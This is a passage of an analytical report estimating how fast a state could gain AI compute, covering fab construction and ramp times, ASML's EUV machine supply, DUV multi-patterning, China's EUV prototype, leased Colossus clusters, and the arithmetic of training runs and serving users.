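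SK Hynix built M15X beside an existing fab, where it already had staff and suppliers, and knew it could sell all the high-bandwidth memory it made. Crews began installing tools after only 18 months. But SK Hynix had first started the project in 2022 and stopped when memory prices collapsed. The time in the table would be much longer if it were measured from 2022.

The empty buildings in Arizona and Texas suggest that a state could prepare by paying for the shell and cleanroom in advance and leaving out the tools until it needed the chips. By Exyte's figures, this would cost only about a quarter as much as the whole fab. Judging by Fab 18 and Arizona 1, production would start one to two years after the first tools were installed. On TSMC's April call, a JPMorgan analyst asked whether the company would build extra cleanroom space for the same reason. Wei replied that TSMC was speeding up both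 cleanrooms and tool purchases. Building cleanrooms in advance only works if toolmakers can deliver on short notice, and they currently have long queues.

### Why a new fab starts slowly

A fab's ramp begins on its first day of volume production, when only some of its tools are running and many of its chips don't work. Output rises as crews install more tools, operators run them for more hours, and engineers find the causes of defects.

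Finding these causes is called yield learning, because yield is the share of dies that work. In the simplest model, defects fall at random across the wafer:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the area of the die in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. Suppose a new fab has 0.5 defects per square centimeter. A 1-square-centimeter phone chip then has a yield of 61%, but an 8-square-centimeter AI processor die has a yield of only 2%. If engineers reduce the defect density to 0.1, the yields rise to 90% and 45%. Designers of large AI chips add spare circuits so that they can still sell a die with a few faults, which is how yields can reach the 80% assumed earlier for Nvidia's GB200. Still, a state that wants AI processors needs a much cleaner process than one that wants phone chips.

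A simple example shows how much output the ramp costs. A fab designed for 20,000 wafers a month takes 18 months to reach that level, and its yield rises from 40% to 80% over the same period. If both increase steadily, then after *t* months:

share of full output = x(1 + x) ÷ 2, where x = t ÷ 18

In its first year, the fab makes as many working dies as it would in 2.9 months at full output. After 18 months, the total reaches 7.5 months' worth. If the fab made only GB200 dies, and packaging and memory kept up, it could supply about 15 million H100e a year at full output and about 3.5 million in its first year.

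The ramp therefore matters most to a state that wants to serve AI to a whole population. In this example, the fab would make enough dies for a cluster of 100,000 H100e after little more than two months. The example assumes that the process already works at another fab. A newcomer might have a yield close to zero on its first wafers, and could then spend a year or more improving it before it had enough dies for one cluster.

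TSMC's newest process, which makes 2-nanometer chips, entered volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in the last quarter of 2025. It contributed 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to TSMC. Given the capacity that TSMC plans to add in 2027, output will still be growing fast in the process's second year. A ramp can also lower profit margins for years. The 3-nanometer process has been in production since late 2022, but TSMC expected its margin to reach the company's average only in the second half of 2026.

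### Does Wei's estimate hold?

Wei gave his estimate in reply to questions about competitors, and TSMC benefits if customers believe that rivals will need a long time. He also didn't define when a fab counts as built. If he meant the time from groundbreaking to volume production, Fab 18 and Kumamoto 1 fit his estimate of two to three years. Arizona 1 took more than three and a half years, and Arizona 2 will take at least four and a half, though partly by TSMC's choice.

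All of the finished fabs took longer than VerWey's average of 22 months. His data include many small and simple fabs from the 1990s, and the database may record first production of any kind, which comes before volume production. Wei's range is a better guide than VerWey's average for an advanced fab today.

TSMC's latest fabs in Taiwan could take less than two years. In October the company announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement, 周 reports. TSMC may have started preparing the site earlier, as it must have done for the Tainan fab it announced in April 2026, which is due to open in the first half of 2027. Two years is therefore not a hard minimum for a company that repeats a design on a familiar site with a process it knows well.

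TSMC can build many fabs at once. It has nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging plants in development, 13 of them in Taiwan. A state with enough engineers could do the same, and its tenth fab would not have to open much later than its first. But TSMC had decades of practice to draw on, and it still ran short of skilled people when it expanded to Arizona.

The 2-nanometer process is ramping up at a pace closer to Wei's upper figure of two years than to his lower one. A copy of an existing fab should ramp up faster, because TSMC can transfer the settings of each tool.

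These estimates assume that the company already has a process to use. In July Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a new technology such as TSMC's next process, build the capacity and ramp it up. Some of the development happens while the fab is being built, so a state can't simply add the two figures. But a state that could neither license a process nor persuade a chipmaker to build there would have to allow at least the five to seven years that the world's most experienced company needs.

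### Terafab's two-year plan

Tesla and SpaceX are trying to go faster with Terafab, a chip complex they are building in Grimes County, Texas. Elon Musk launched it in March 2026 without giving a production date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*. He wants to make and package processors and memory in the same building. The long-term target is to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, about 50 times his estimate of current global output.

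In April, SpaceX broke ground on a research fab in Austin, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). Teslarati's *Space finally faced the people living next to its next Terafab mega-project* reports that in August, SpaceX representatives told Grimes County residents that foundation work at the main site would begin almost immediately. Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, dates the start of the $16.8 billion first phase to October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026).

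On October 20 Musk told investors he hoped for a test chip from Austin in May or June 2027 and volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called the dates very aggressive and said, "I put big error bars on this," according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. The next table compares his plan with other construction times, all counted from October 2026.

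| Basis | Months from groundbreaking | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's plan | 21–26 | July to December 2028 |
| Average Taiwanese fab, 2010s | 21 | July 2028 |
| Wei's estimate | 24–36 | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| TSMC Fab 18 | 27–29 | January to March 2029 |
| Average US fab, 2010s | 30 | April 2029 |
| TSMC Kumamoto 1 | 32 | June 2029 |
| TSMC Arizona 1 | 42–44 | April to June 2030 |

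Musk's later date falls just within Wei's range, so the plan is less outlandish than it sounds. But to meet that date, a company that has never run an advanced fab would have to build one in Texas at or near the average Taiwanese pace. Based on Kumamoto 1 and Arizona 1, which are better comparisons, the fab would open between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Even if it opens on schedule, the first phase would reach full output between mid-2029 and the end of 2030, given Wei's estimate of one to two years for the ramp.

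Terafab has some advantages. SpaceX has tax breaks from the county and the state, and water from a nearby reservoir. It also has guaranteed demand from Musk's own companies, which Samsung and Intel lacked. It plans to generate its own electricity from gas instead of waiting for the Texas grid, though it will have to compete for turbines.

The manufacturing process is a bigger risk than the building. Terafab plans to use 14A, a new Intel process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). It would have to bring the process to a new site with a new workforce. The test chip will contain simple memory circuits, which chipmakers often use to find faults in a process. If the chip works in June 2027, Terafab will have 13 to 18 months to reach volume production. Rapidus allowed itself about two years for the same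 stage.

TSMC could reduce this risk, because it has proven processes and engineers who have opened many fabs. The two sides have discussed a partnership, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any fab it takes part in. According to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*, Musk says his companies will build and run Terafab themselves and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it.

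It is also uncertain when the tools will arrive. Musk expects to start commissioning equipment in the first half of 2027, according to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026), and he thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, he didn't answer directly. Unofficial sources expect the first one in mid-2027, about when the test chip is due. If that is right, SpaceX will either make the test chip without its own EUV machine or finish it late.

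## How fast lithography machines can be supplied

SpaceX could get an EUV machine by mid-2027 only if it ordered early or got lucky. ASML (2026) reported that by July 2026 customers had ordered nearly all the EUV machines it could make in 2027. *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of the company's quarterly results interview, reports that by October many of the incoming orders were for 2028, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 or 2030. A new customer who orders today can therefore expect a machine in 2028 at the earliest, unless another customer gives up its place.

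### What an EUV machine does

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask that carries part of a circuit pattern and projects a reduced image of it onto the wafer. The finest lines it can print in one exposure depend on the light and the optics:

finest line = k × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's process and can't fall below 0.25. If k is 0.3, the best DUV machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and an NA of 1.35, print lines about 43 nanometers wide. An ordinary EUV machine, with 13.5 nanometers and 0.33, gets down to 12. The newest type, High NA, has an aperture of 0.55 and gets down to 7. (Names such as "3-nanometer" are labels for generations of chips and no longer match any measured width.)

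To make EUV light, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and turns them into plasma, which emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so about 3% is left after ten mirrors.

Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that used to lead the lithography market, gave up on EUV, leaving ASML as the only supplier. A competitor would have to replicate a large supply chain. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, the company has 5,100 suppliers, who provide about 80% of the materials and parts in its products. The German firm Carl Zeiss SMT makes all the mirrors and other critical optics under an exclusive arrangement. ASML warns that if Zeiss stopped supplying them for long, ASML would "effectively cease to be able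 to conduct" its business.

### From the order to the first wafers

Zeiss has to make the optics before ASML can finish a machine, and each model needs its own set. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that the company expected to run out of the older NXE:3600D in 2026 because it would have used up the last of that model's optics (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The light source comes from San Diego, and ASML assembles and tests the machine in the Netherlands.

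Few public figures exist for these early steps, but order and delivery dates give the total wait. A machine ordered in December 2026 for delivery in 2028 takes 13 to 25 months. ASML's accounts suggest a similar wait, since it ended 2025 with orders worth €38.8 billion. EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion that year, or 48% of its revenue from machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. That puts total machine revenue at about €24 billion, so the orders equaled about 19 months of machine sales.

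The wait was shorter a year ago. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that in January 2026 ASML's managers still thought there was "plenty of time" to deal with demand for 2027. They also said that holding parts with long lead times lets ASML respond faster. Six months later, ASML was almost sold out for 2027. Most of a newcomer's wait is therefore time in the queue, which a government could cut by persuading or paying another customer to give up its place.

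ASML used to send all its machines by air but now ships some by sea, which adds weeks. Its engineers then reassemble each machine in the customer's cleanroom. Rapidus received its first EUV machine in mid-December 2024 and printed its first pattern on April 1, 2025, three and a half months later. High NA machines are larger, and ASML has said that installing one takes about 250 engineers and six months.

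Qualification takes longer than installation because the chipmaker has to tune the machine together with the rest of the process. In a new fab, this work takes up part of the one to two years between the first tools and volume production. Adding a machine to a running fab is quicker because the process already works and engineers only have to match the new machine to the existing ones.

A machine's owner also remains dependent on ASML, which has around 10,000 people in customer support. A state that seized a fab would get working machines but would soon need parts and engineers that only ASML can send.

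### ASML's output since 2020

The table shows how many EUV machines ASML booked as sold each year, followed by its plans. The figures up to 2025 include a few High NA machines, but the plans exclude them.

| Year | EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 |
| 2021 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 |
| 2023 | 53 |
| 2024 | 44 |
| 2025 | 48 |
| 2026 | About 65 |
| 2027 | About 85 (plan) |
| 2028 | About 110 (under study) |

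Output had been roughly flat for three years when demand rose. In January 2026 ASML (2026) reported that many customers had sharply raised their medium-term capacity plans in the preceding months. In April ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 ordinary EUV machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. By July ASML (2026) had raised its forecast to about 65 machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and it was looking into a further 30% increase for 2028. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even these increases would not meet demand.

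Going from 44 ordinary EUV machines in 2025 to 65 in 2026 is an increase of almost half in one year, which is very fast for something this complicated. But ASML and its suppliers had largely prepared the capacity for it. In November 2022, ASML set out to build enough capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, and then orders fell short. Without that preparation, ASML would be unlikely to increase supply as fast.

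Zeiss's production capacity is more likely than cleanroom space to limit ASML's output for now. ASML's annual report states that Zeiss's capacity restricts how many lithography machines ASML can make. Fouquet told investors in July that ASML could reach 110 machines a year by using its existing cleanrooms better. Skilled people are scarce at both companies, because few engineers from other industries have the right experience and ASML has to train its own.

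Fear of a slump also holds back expansion. ASML notes that it and its suppliers could be left with idle capacity if demand fell. In 2025 it prepared for much lower demand for immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type, but demand did not drop, and ASML spent the first part of 2026 speeding production up again. A government could remove this risk by guaranteeing to buy the machines, but Zeiss would still need time to train people and equip new workshops, so a guarantee given today would probably have little effect on deliveries before 2028.

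Higher prices would have even less effect in the short run. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML sold 17 EUV machines for $4.59 billion, or about $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML has since finished renegotiating prices with its main customers, but the full effect won't show until 2028 because so many machines are already on order.

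### More wafers from each machine

Printing capacity is growing faster than the number of machines because newer models print more wafers an hour. The NXE:3600D, which ASML is phasing out, handles 160 wafers an hour. Its successor, the NXE:3800E, handles 230, and the NXE:3800F, due in small numbers in 2027, will handle 260. Dassen estimated that shipping 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines. That estimate is consistent with about three in ten of the 2026 machines being the NXE:3600D.

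Chipmakers can also upgrade the machines they have. ASML raised the speed of the NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour in early 2026. Upgrading 23 machines this way adds as much capacity as buying one new machine, without waiting until 2028 or finding floor space. Many upgrades are mostly software and take little machine time. Customers have bought so many that ASML expects its revenue from service and upgrades to grow by about half in 2026.

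ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that should allow 330 wafers an hour by 2031. High NA machines can also save time by printing in one exposure some patterns that now take three. The current High NA model handles 175 wafers an hour. An ordinary machine running at 230 exposures an hour finishes only about 77 layers an hour if each layer needs three exposures, so for such patterns a High NA machine produces more than twice as many layers.

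ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel had begun using High NA EUV for some layers of a laptop processor. Samsung plans to start using it in volume production in 2028 and TSMC around 2030, so it will add little to the supply of AI chips before then.

These upgrades benefit only companies that already own EUV machines, so access to an ally's fab is worth more than a place in ASML's queue, and a state with neither gains nothing from an upgrade.

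### How many machines a gigawatt needs

A lithography machine lasts for many years, so the useful measure is how many gigawatts of new AI hardware it can support each year. The next table shows the calculation for one gigawatt of IT power capacity filled with Nvidia's GB200 processors, using the same assumptions about processor wafers as the earlier example with 10,000 wafers a month.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
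|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 1,240 H100e per megawatt, as at Abilene | 1.24 million H100e |
| Processors | 2.5 H100e each | 496,000 |
| Processor wafers | 24.5 finished processors per wafer | 20,200 |
| EUV exposures for processors | 20 per wafer | 405,000 |
| Memory wafers | 8 stacks per processor, 8 dies per stack, 340 good dies per wafer | 93,000 |
| EUV exposures for memory | 4 per wafer | 374,000 |
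| Total exposures | | About 780,000 |

The memory figures are rough because each manufacturer uses EUV for a different number of layers. Twenty exposures is probably too many for the GB200, which belongs to the 5-nanometer generation, but about right for newer chips. The table also leaves out host processors, network chips and ordinary server memory.

An NXE:3800E that ran at its rated speed for 90% of the year would make 1.8 million exposures, and a gigawatt would need less than half a machine. In practice, machines are much slower. ASML rates them at a standard amount of light per wafer, but chipmakers often use more to get cleaner patterns, which takes longer. Machines also spend time printing test wafers and waiting for batches. In a podcast interview in March 2026, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis assumed 75 exposures an hour. At that speed, a machine makes about 590,000 exposures a year,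 and a gigawatt needs 1.3 machines.

Patel's own estimate was about 3.5 machines, for Nvidia's newer Rubin generation. He counted some 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer chips, 170,000 of memory and a few thousand others, which together need about 2 million exposures. His count includes more of the chips in a rack than the table does, and a new chip may also have lower yields at first, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap in processor wafers. It seems safest to use 1.3 as a low estimate and 3.5 as a high one.

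At $270 million each, the 3.5 lithography machines needed to print a gigawatt's worth of chips in a year cost less than $1 billion. That is about 2.5% of Epoch AI's $38 billion figure for a gigawatt of IT power, and the same machines can print another gigawatt's worth the next year. AI companies could afford to pay several times the current price. The machines are scarce because ASML can make only a limited number of them.

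By the end of 2026, ASML will have sold about 380 EUV machines, including about 60 sold before 2020. If a quarter of them were used to make AI chips and their memory, they could support about 27 gigawatts a year by Patel's estimate of the machines needed per gigawatt, and about 73 by the lower estimate. Both figures are somewhat high, because old machines are slower and some are in laboratories. JLL's forecast for all data centers, including those that don't run AI, amounts to about 20 gigawatts of new capacity a year until 2030.

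The world's EUV machines could therefore print enough chips for that forecast if chipmakers devoted enough machine time to AI. Phones, laptops and ordinary memory take up most of that time today. If AI got only 12%, roughly its share of advanced processor dies in 2025, the machines would support 13 gigawatts a year by Patel's estimate, which is below JLL's forecast. New machines relieve the shortage gradually. If all 65 from 2026 went to AI, they would add 19 to 50 gigawatts a year once in full use, but many are going to memory makers or will print chips for other purposes.

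The chips for a single cluster of 100,000 H100e need roughly 60,000 to 160,000 exposures, which one machine could make in 6 to 14 weeks. A state with access to even one well-run EUV fab would therefore have enough lithography capacity for a cluster of that size.

### Printing fine patterns with DUV machines

A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine patterns by splitting each one into several coarser ones, a technique called multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the chipmaker prints and etches every second line, then uses a second mask to add the lines in between. In a more refined version, it prints a line, coats the sides with a thin film and removes the line, which leaves two thin walls in place of one thick line. Repeating the process produces four walls. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has made 7-nanometer chips with such methods.

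Each extra pattern needs its own coating, exposure, etching, cleaning and measurement. ASML's customers reported that replacing three EUV exposures with a single High NA exposure cut the process steps for that layer from about 100 to 10. That comparison is between two kinds of EUV machine, but DUV multi-patterning adds the same sort of steps, and usually more of them.

Suppose that a process has 80 patterning rounds, 20 of them with EUV, and that each EUV round becomes three rounds with DUV. The total rises from 80 to 120. If production time grows in proportion, a wafer that took 14 to 20 weeks now takes 21 to 30. Yield suffers too, because every pattern has to line up with the others to within a few nanometers. If each of the 40 extra rounds spoils just 0.5% of the dies, then

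new yield = 80% × 0.995⁴⁰ = 65%

A government that needs the chips can tolerate these losses, but they get worse with each generation because finer patterns need more splits. A process can eventually yield almost no working large dies.

The lithography machines are the lesser problem. The immersion DUV machines ASML will ship in 2027 are rated at 330 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for an EUV machine, so 60 DUV exposures take about twice as much machine time as 20 EUV exposures. The real difference may be smaller, because DUV machines have more light than they need and run closer to their rated speed. The chipmaker also has to buy many more etching and coating tools and find cleanroom space for them.

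DUV machines are easier to get. ASML plans to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and is studying a further 30% increase for 2028. An analyst whose question Dolphin Research relayed assumed a delivery time of three to six months, but that was before the latest rush of orders. ASML also needs a Dutch export license to sell immersion machines outside the EU. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025) names the NXT:1980Di, an older model, as one that ASML could still sell to China.

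Used machines add little to the supply. About 95% of the machines ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and the company resold only 25 machines, counting all types, in the first three quarters of 2026.

### Building an EUV machine without ASML

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and customers began selling chips made with the technology in 2019. According to its own records, the company introduced its current EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first machine for volume production in 2018. ASML spent those five years working on a machine that already printed wafers but was too slow and broke down too often to be worth using.

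High NA is the best guide to how long a new EUV machine takes to develop once the basic problems are solved. The program took more than ten years to reach production, even though ASML had the same light source technology, the same partner in Zeiss and customers ready to pay, and designed the new platform to share as many parts as possible with the old one.

China is at an earlier stage in developing EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters 2030 was more realistic.

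There are good reasons to think China could beat ASML's 18 years. Its engineers know that the method works and which approaches ASML abandoned. According to Reuters, the team includes former ASML engineers and has used parts from older ASML machines bought secondhand. A state program also doesn't need to make a profit, so it can accept a machine that is huge, slow and expensive to run, which ASML could never have sold.

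The main reason for doubt is the optics. Reuters reported that the prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to get mirrors like those from Zeiss. Former employees can explain how a mirror should perform, but someone still has to polish it to within a fraction of a nanometer, which Zeiss spent decades learning to do. Without good mirrors, a bright light source is of little use. In April 2025 Fouquet said that China would need many years to build such a machine. He has a commercial interest in the matter, but it is not obvious which answer would help ASML, since a threat from China could also help it argue against export controls.

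At ASML's pace of development, the Chinese prototype would lead to commercial chips in 2043 if it is comparable to ASML's 2001 prototype, or to a machine for volume production in 2030 if it is as good as ASML's 2013 platform. The second comparison looks too generous, because the Chinese machine had yet to make a chip, while chipmakers had been printing test patterns with ASML's earlier EUV machines for years by 2013. A few working chips by 2030 seem possible, with reliable production some years later.

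But a country that only wants one large cluster could make the processors with a few slow, unreliable machines. If China had two machines that each made 20 exposures an hour, less than a tenth of the rated speed of ASML's current model, and ran only half the time, together they would make about 175,000 exposures a year. If China can match the GB200's design and 80% of the processor dies work, the processors for 100,000 H100e take about 1,600 wafers, or 33,000 exposures. Even if only 20% of the dies worked, the two machines could print enough in about nine months. China could make the memory without EUV, as Micron did for years. Making enough processors for a gigawatt of capacity a year at the 20% yield would take nearly 20 of these machines.

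## From installed chips to a trained model or a mass service

A state can skip every step from lithography to fit-out if it takes over AI chips already in use for something else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100e, so a cluster of 100,000 H100e is about half a percent of that total. The state still needs time to get hold of the chips and then to train a model on them or set up a service.

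### How quickly the Colossus chips changed users

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1 and get more than 220,000 Nvidia processors "within the month". According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), capacity would ramp up in May and June at a reduced fee, before Anthropic started paying $1.25 billion a month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the agreements cover about 325,000 processors across both Colossus sites. Anthropic was therefore supposed to get access to all of them in about two months, while xAI, by its own count, needed 214 days to build Colossus 1 alone.

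SpaceX's revenue suggests that the handover went roughly to plan. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from SpaceX's accounts that one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid about $1.68 billion a month in the third quarter. That is more than the full fee agreed in the spring, because the companies had since added capacity.

Google's lease took longer to fill. It signed on June 5 for about 110,000 processors at $920 million a month, ramping up through September. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google could cancel if SpaceX missed a September 30 deadline, and Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* adds that Google could instead take fewer processors for less money. A customer hardly needs such a clause for chips that are already running and available, so SpaceX probably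 still had to install some of them or finish using them itself. Google pays about $8,400 a month per processor and Anthropic pays $3,800, which suggests that Google is getting newer ones.

As of late November 2026, SpaceX's leases with Anthropic and Google required it to wait at least four months to recover chips that it could physically hand over in one or two. Elon Musk had described the Anthropic deal in May as a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." He told people that SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce, according to The Next Web. But the companies later extended the commitment. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that under the terms Anthropic disclosed in the fall, neither side can give the required 90 days' notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for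 the other. The filing quoted in robonomics' *SpaceX* allows 90 days' notice on the Google lease only after December 31, 2026.

In June SpaceX told US regulators that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to say this, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on the contracts and so didn't have to publish them. But the leases support the claim for customers like Anthropic and Google, whose engineers already run large fleets of chips. A government without such engineers would have to take over the operator's staff along with the chips.

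### The arithmetic of a training run

The amount of computation in a training run follows from a short formula:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest while waiting for data or for each other. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its Llama 3.1-405B model, so 40% is a fair assumption for a competent team. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training and half as fast as the 8-bit arithmetic that defines an H100e. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so 100,000 H100s yield

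100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for well-known models and with the figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, whose training run Epoch AI calls the largest known.

| Model | Estimated operations | Days on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 43 |
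| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 133 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 |

No comparable public estimate was found for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI finds that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by the summer of 2026. Such a run would take 100,000 H100s two years, and a million H100s 72 days. This is only an extrapolation, but it implies that a cluster of 100,000 H100s can probably reproduce the frontier models of 2025 much more easily than those of late 2026.

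A state with fewer chips can train for longer, up to a point. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts earlier, it gets more computing time but commits itself to older chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that training methods improve threefold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. For a run of *L* years,

value of the run ∝ L × 4.05^(−L)

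This is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median (range 6 to 14 months). A state with only 20,000 H100s would need 500 days for the run in the example, so it would do better to spend part of that time getting more chips or improving its methods.

The state can start training before the whole cluster is ready. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips in the middle of a run, with some engineering effort. For example, a run might take 100 days on 100,000 H100s. If the chips arrive evenly over 100 days and each starts work at once, half the run is finished when the last one arrives, and the rest takes 50 days. The model is ready on day 150, instead of day 200 if training waits for the last chip.

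### Before and after the run

Before the final training run, developers test data, model designs and settings in many smaller runs, because a mistake in that run can waste months. As Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing." This work takes more computing power than the final run, at least at the companies studied in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws on new evidence from the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

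A state that began this work only after its cluster was running could lose many months. If the experiments took twice as much computation as the final run, they would keep 100,000 H100s busy for 200 days. But most experiments fit on smaller clusters, so a well-prepared team could run them on rented or older chips while crews build the main cluster. The team can also copy published methods, which saves much of the work but leaves it some way behind the best developers. Transformer notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models. Some suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in training methods.

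Hardware often fails during the run. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every half hour. Developers regularly save the model's progress and restart from the last copy, and Meta kept training more than 90% of the time. At 90%, the 100-day run takes 111 days. A flaw in the data or the model design causes a longer delay, since the team may have to go back weeks or start again. Companies rarely publish their failed runs, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

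The first long run, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software, and the developer then tests what it can do and how it could go wrong. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. xAI was much quicker with Grok 3, releasing it about six weeks after Musk announced the end of pretraining in early January 2025. A government that wanted a model only for its own staff could release it in stages and skip some of the tests, but it would risk relying on a model with undiscovered faults.

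Once the chips are running, a prepared team needs about 5 to 11 months, including 111 days for pretraining and six weeks to seven months for the rest. Grok 3 fits the lower end. xAI switched on its first 100,000 processors at Colossus 1 around the start of September 2024, and Epoch AI dates the release of Grok 3, the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to February 2025, about five and a half months later. However, xAI doubled the cluster during that time and had already trained Grok 2.

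### Serving users

Serving a model to users places different demands on the hardware than training it does. The model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many conversations together, so that the chips can read the parameters once and generate a token for each conversation. Each conversation also needs its own memory to store data about its earlier tokens. The number of users the chips can serve therefore depends mostly on how much memory they have and how fast they can read it (the memory bandwidth).

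The next table gives an example with 100,000 H100s in servers of eight. All the figures for the model and its users are assumptions.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion parameters, one byte each | 400 GB |
| Server | 8 H100s with 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s each | 640 GB, 26.8 TB/s |
| Memory left for conversations | 40 GB set aside for other software | 200 GB |
| Conversations per server | 20,000 tokens each, 0.1 MB per token | 100 |
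| Time per pass | 600 GB, read at half the rated speed | 45 milliseconds |
| Output per conversation | One token per pass | 22 tokens a second |
| Output of all 12,500 servers | 2,200 tokens a second each | 28 million tokens a second |

The cluster can hold 1.25 million conversations at once, and it can serve many more people over a day because most users are active only briefly. If each user receives 5,000 tokens a day, which take 225 seconds to generate, and peak demand is three times the average, the cluster can serve 160 million users a day.

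AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more capacity. An agent that works nonstop and keeps 100,000 tokens of earlier work in memory takes up 10 GB, so each server can run only 20 agents and the whole cluster can run 250,000.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because they leave out the work of reading users' prompts, and because reasoning models write many tokens that users never see. OpenAI's fleet offers a rough check. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, served around a billion users, and split its computing power that year about evenly between serving them and research. That comes to roughly 1,150 users per H100e used for serving, compared with 1,600 in the example, and OpenAI's billion includes people who don't use its services every day. At OpenAI's ratio, a country of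 60 million people would need about 52,000 H100e.

Older chips are more useful for this work than you would expect from their H100e count. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, counts as only about 0.3 H100e, but the version with more memory has as much as an H100 and can read it about 60% as fast. If 100,000 of these replaced the H100s in the example, they could hold the same 1.25 million conversations, each at about 13 tokens a second, which is still faster than most people read.

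The chips can also be far apart. Each server in the example answers its own users without exchanging data with the other 12,499, so the servers could be spread across dozens of ordinary data centers. A signal crosses a large country in a few tens of milliseconds, which delays an answer by about as long as the model takes to generate one token. A state that can find only scattered chips can therefore start a mass service much sooner than a large training run, provided it already has a model to serve.

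### Turning a serving fleet to training

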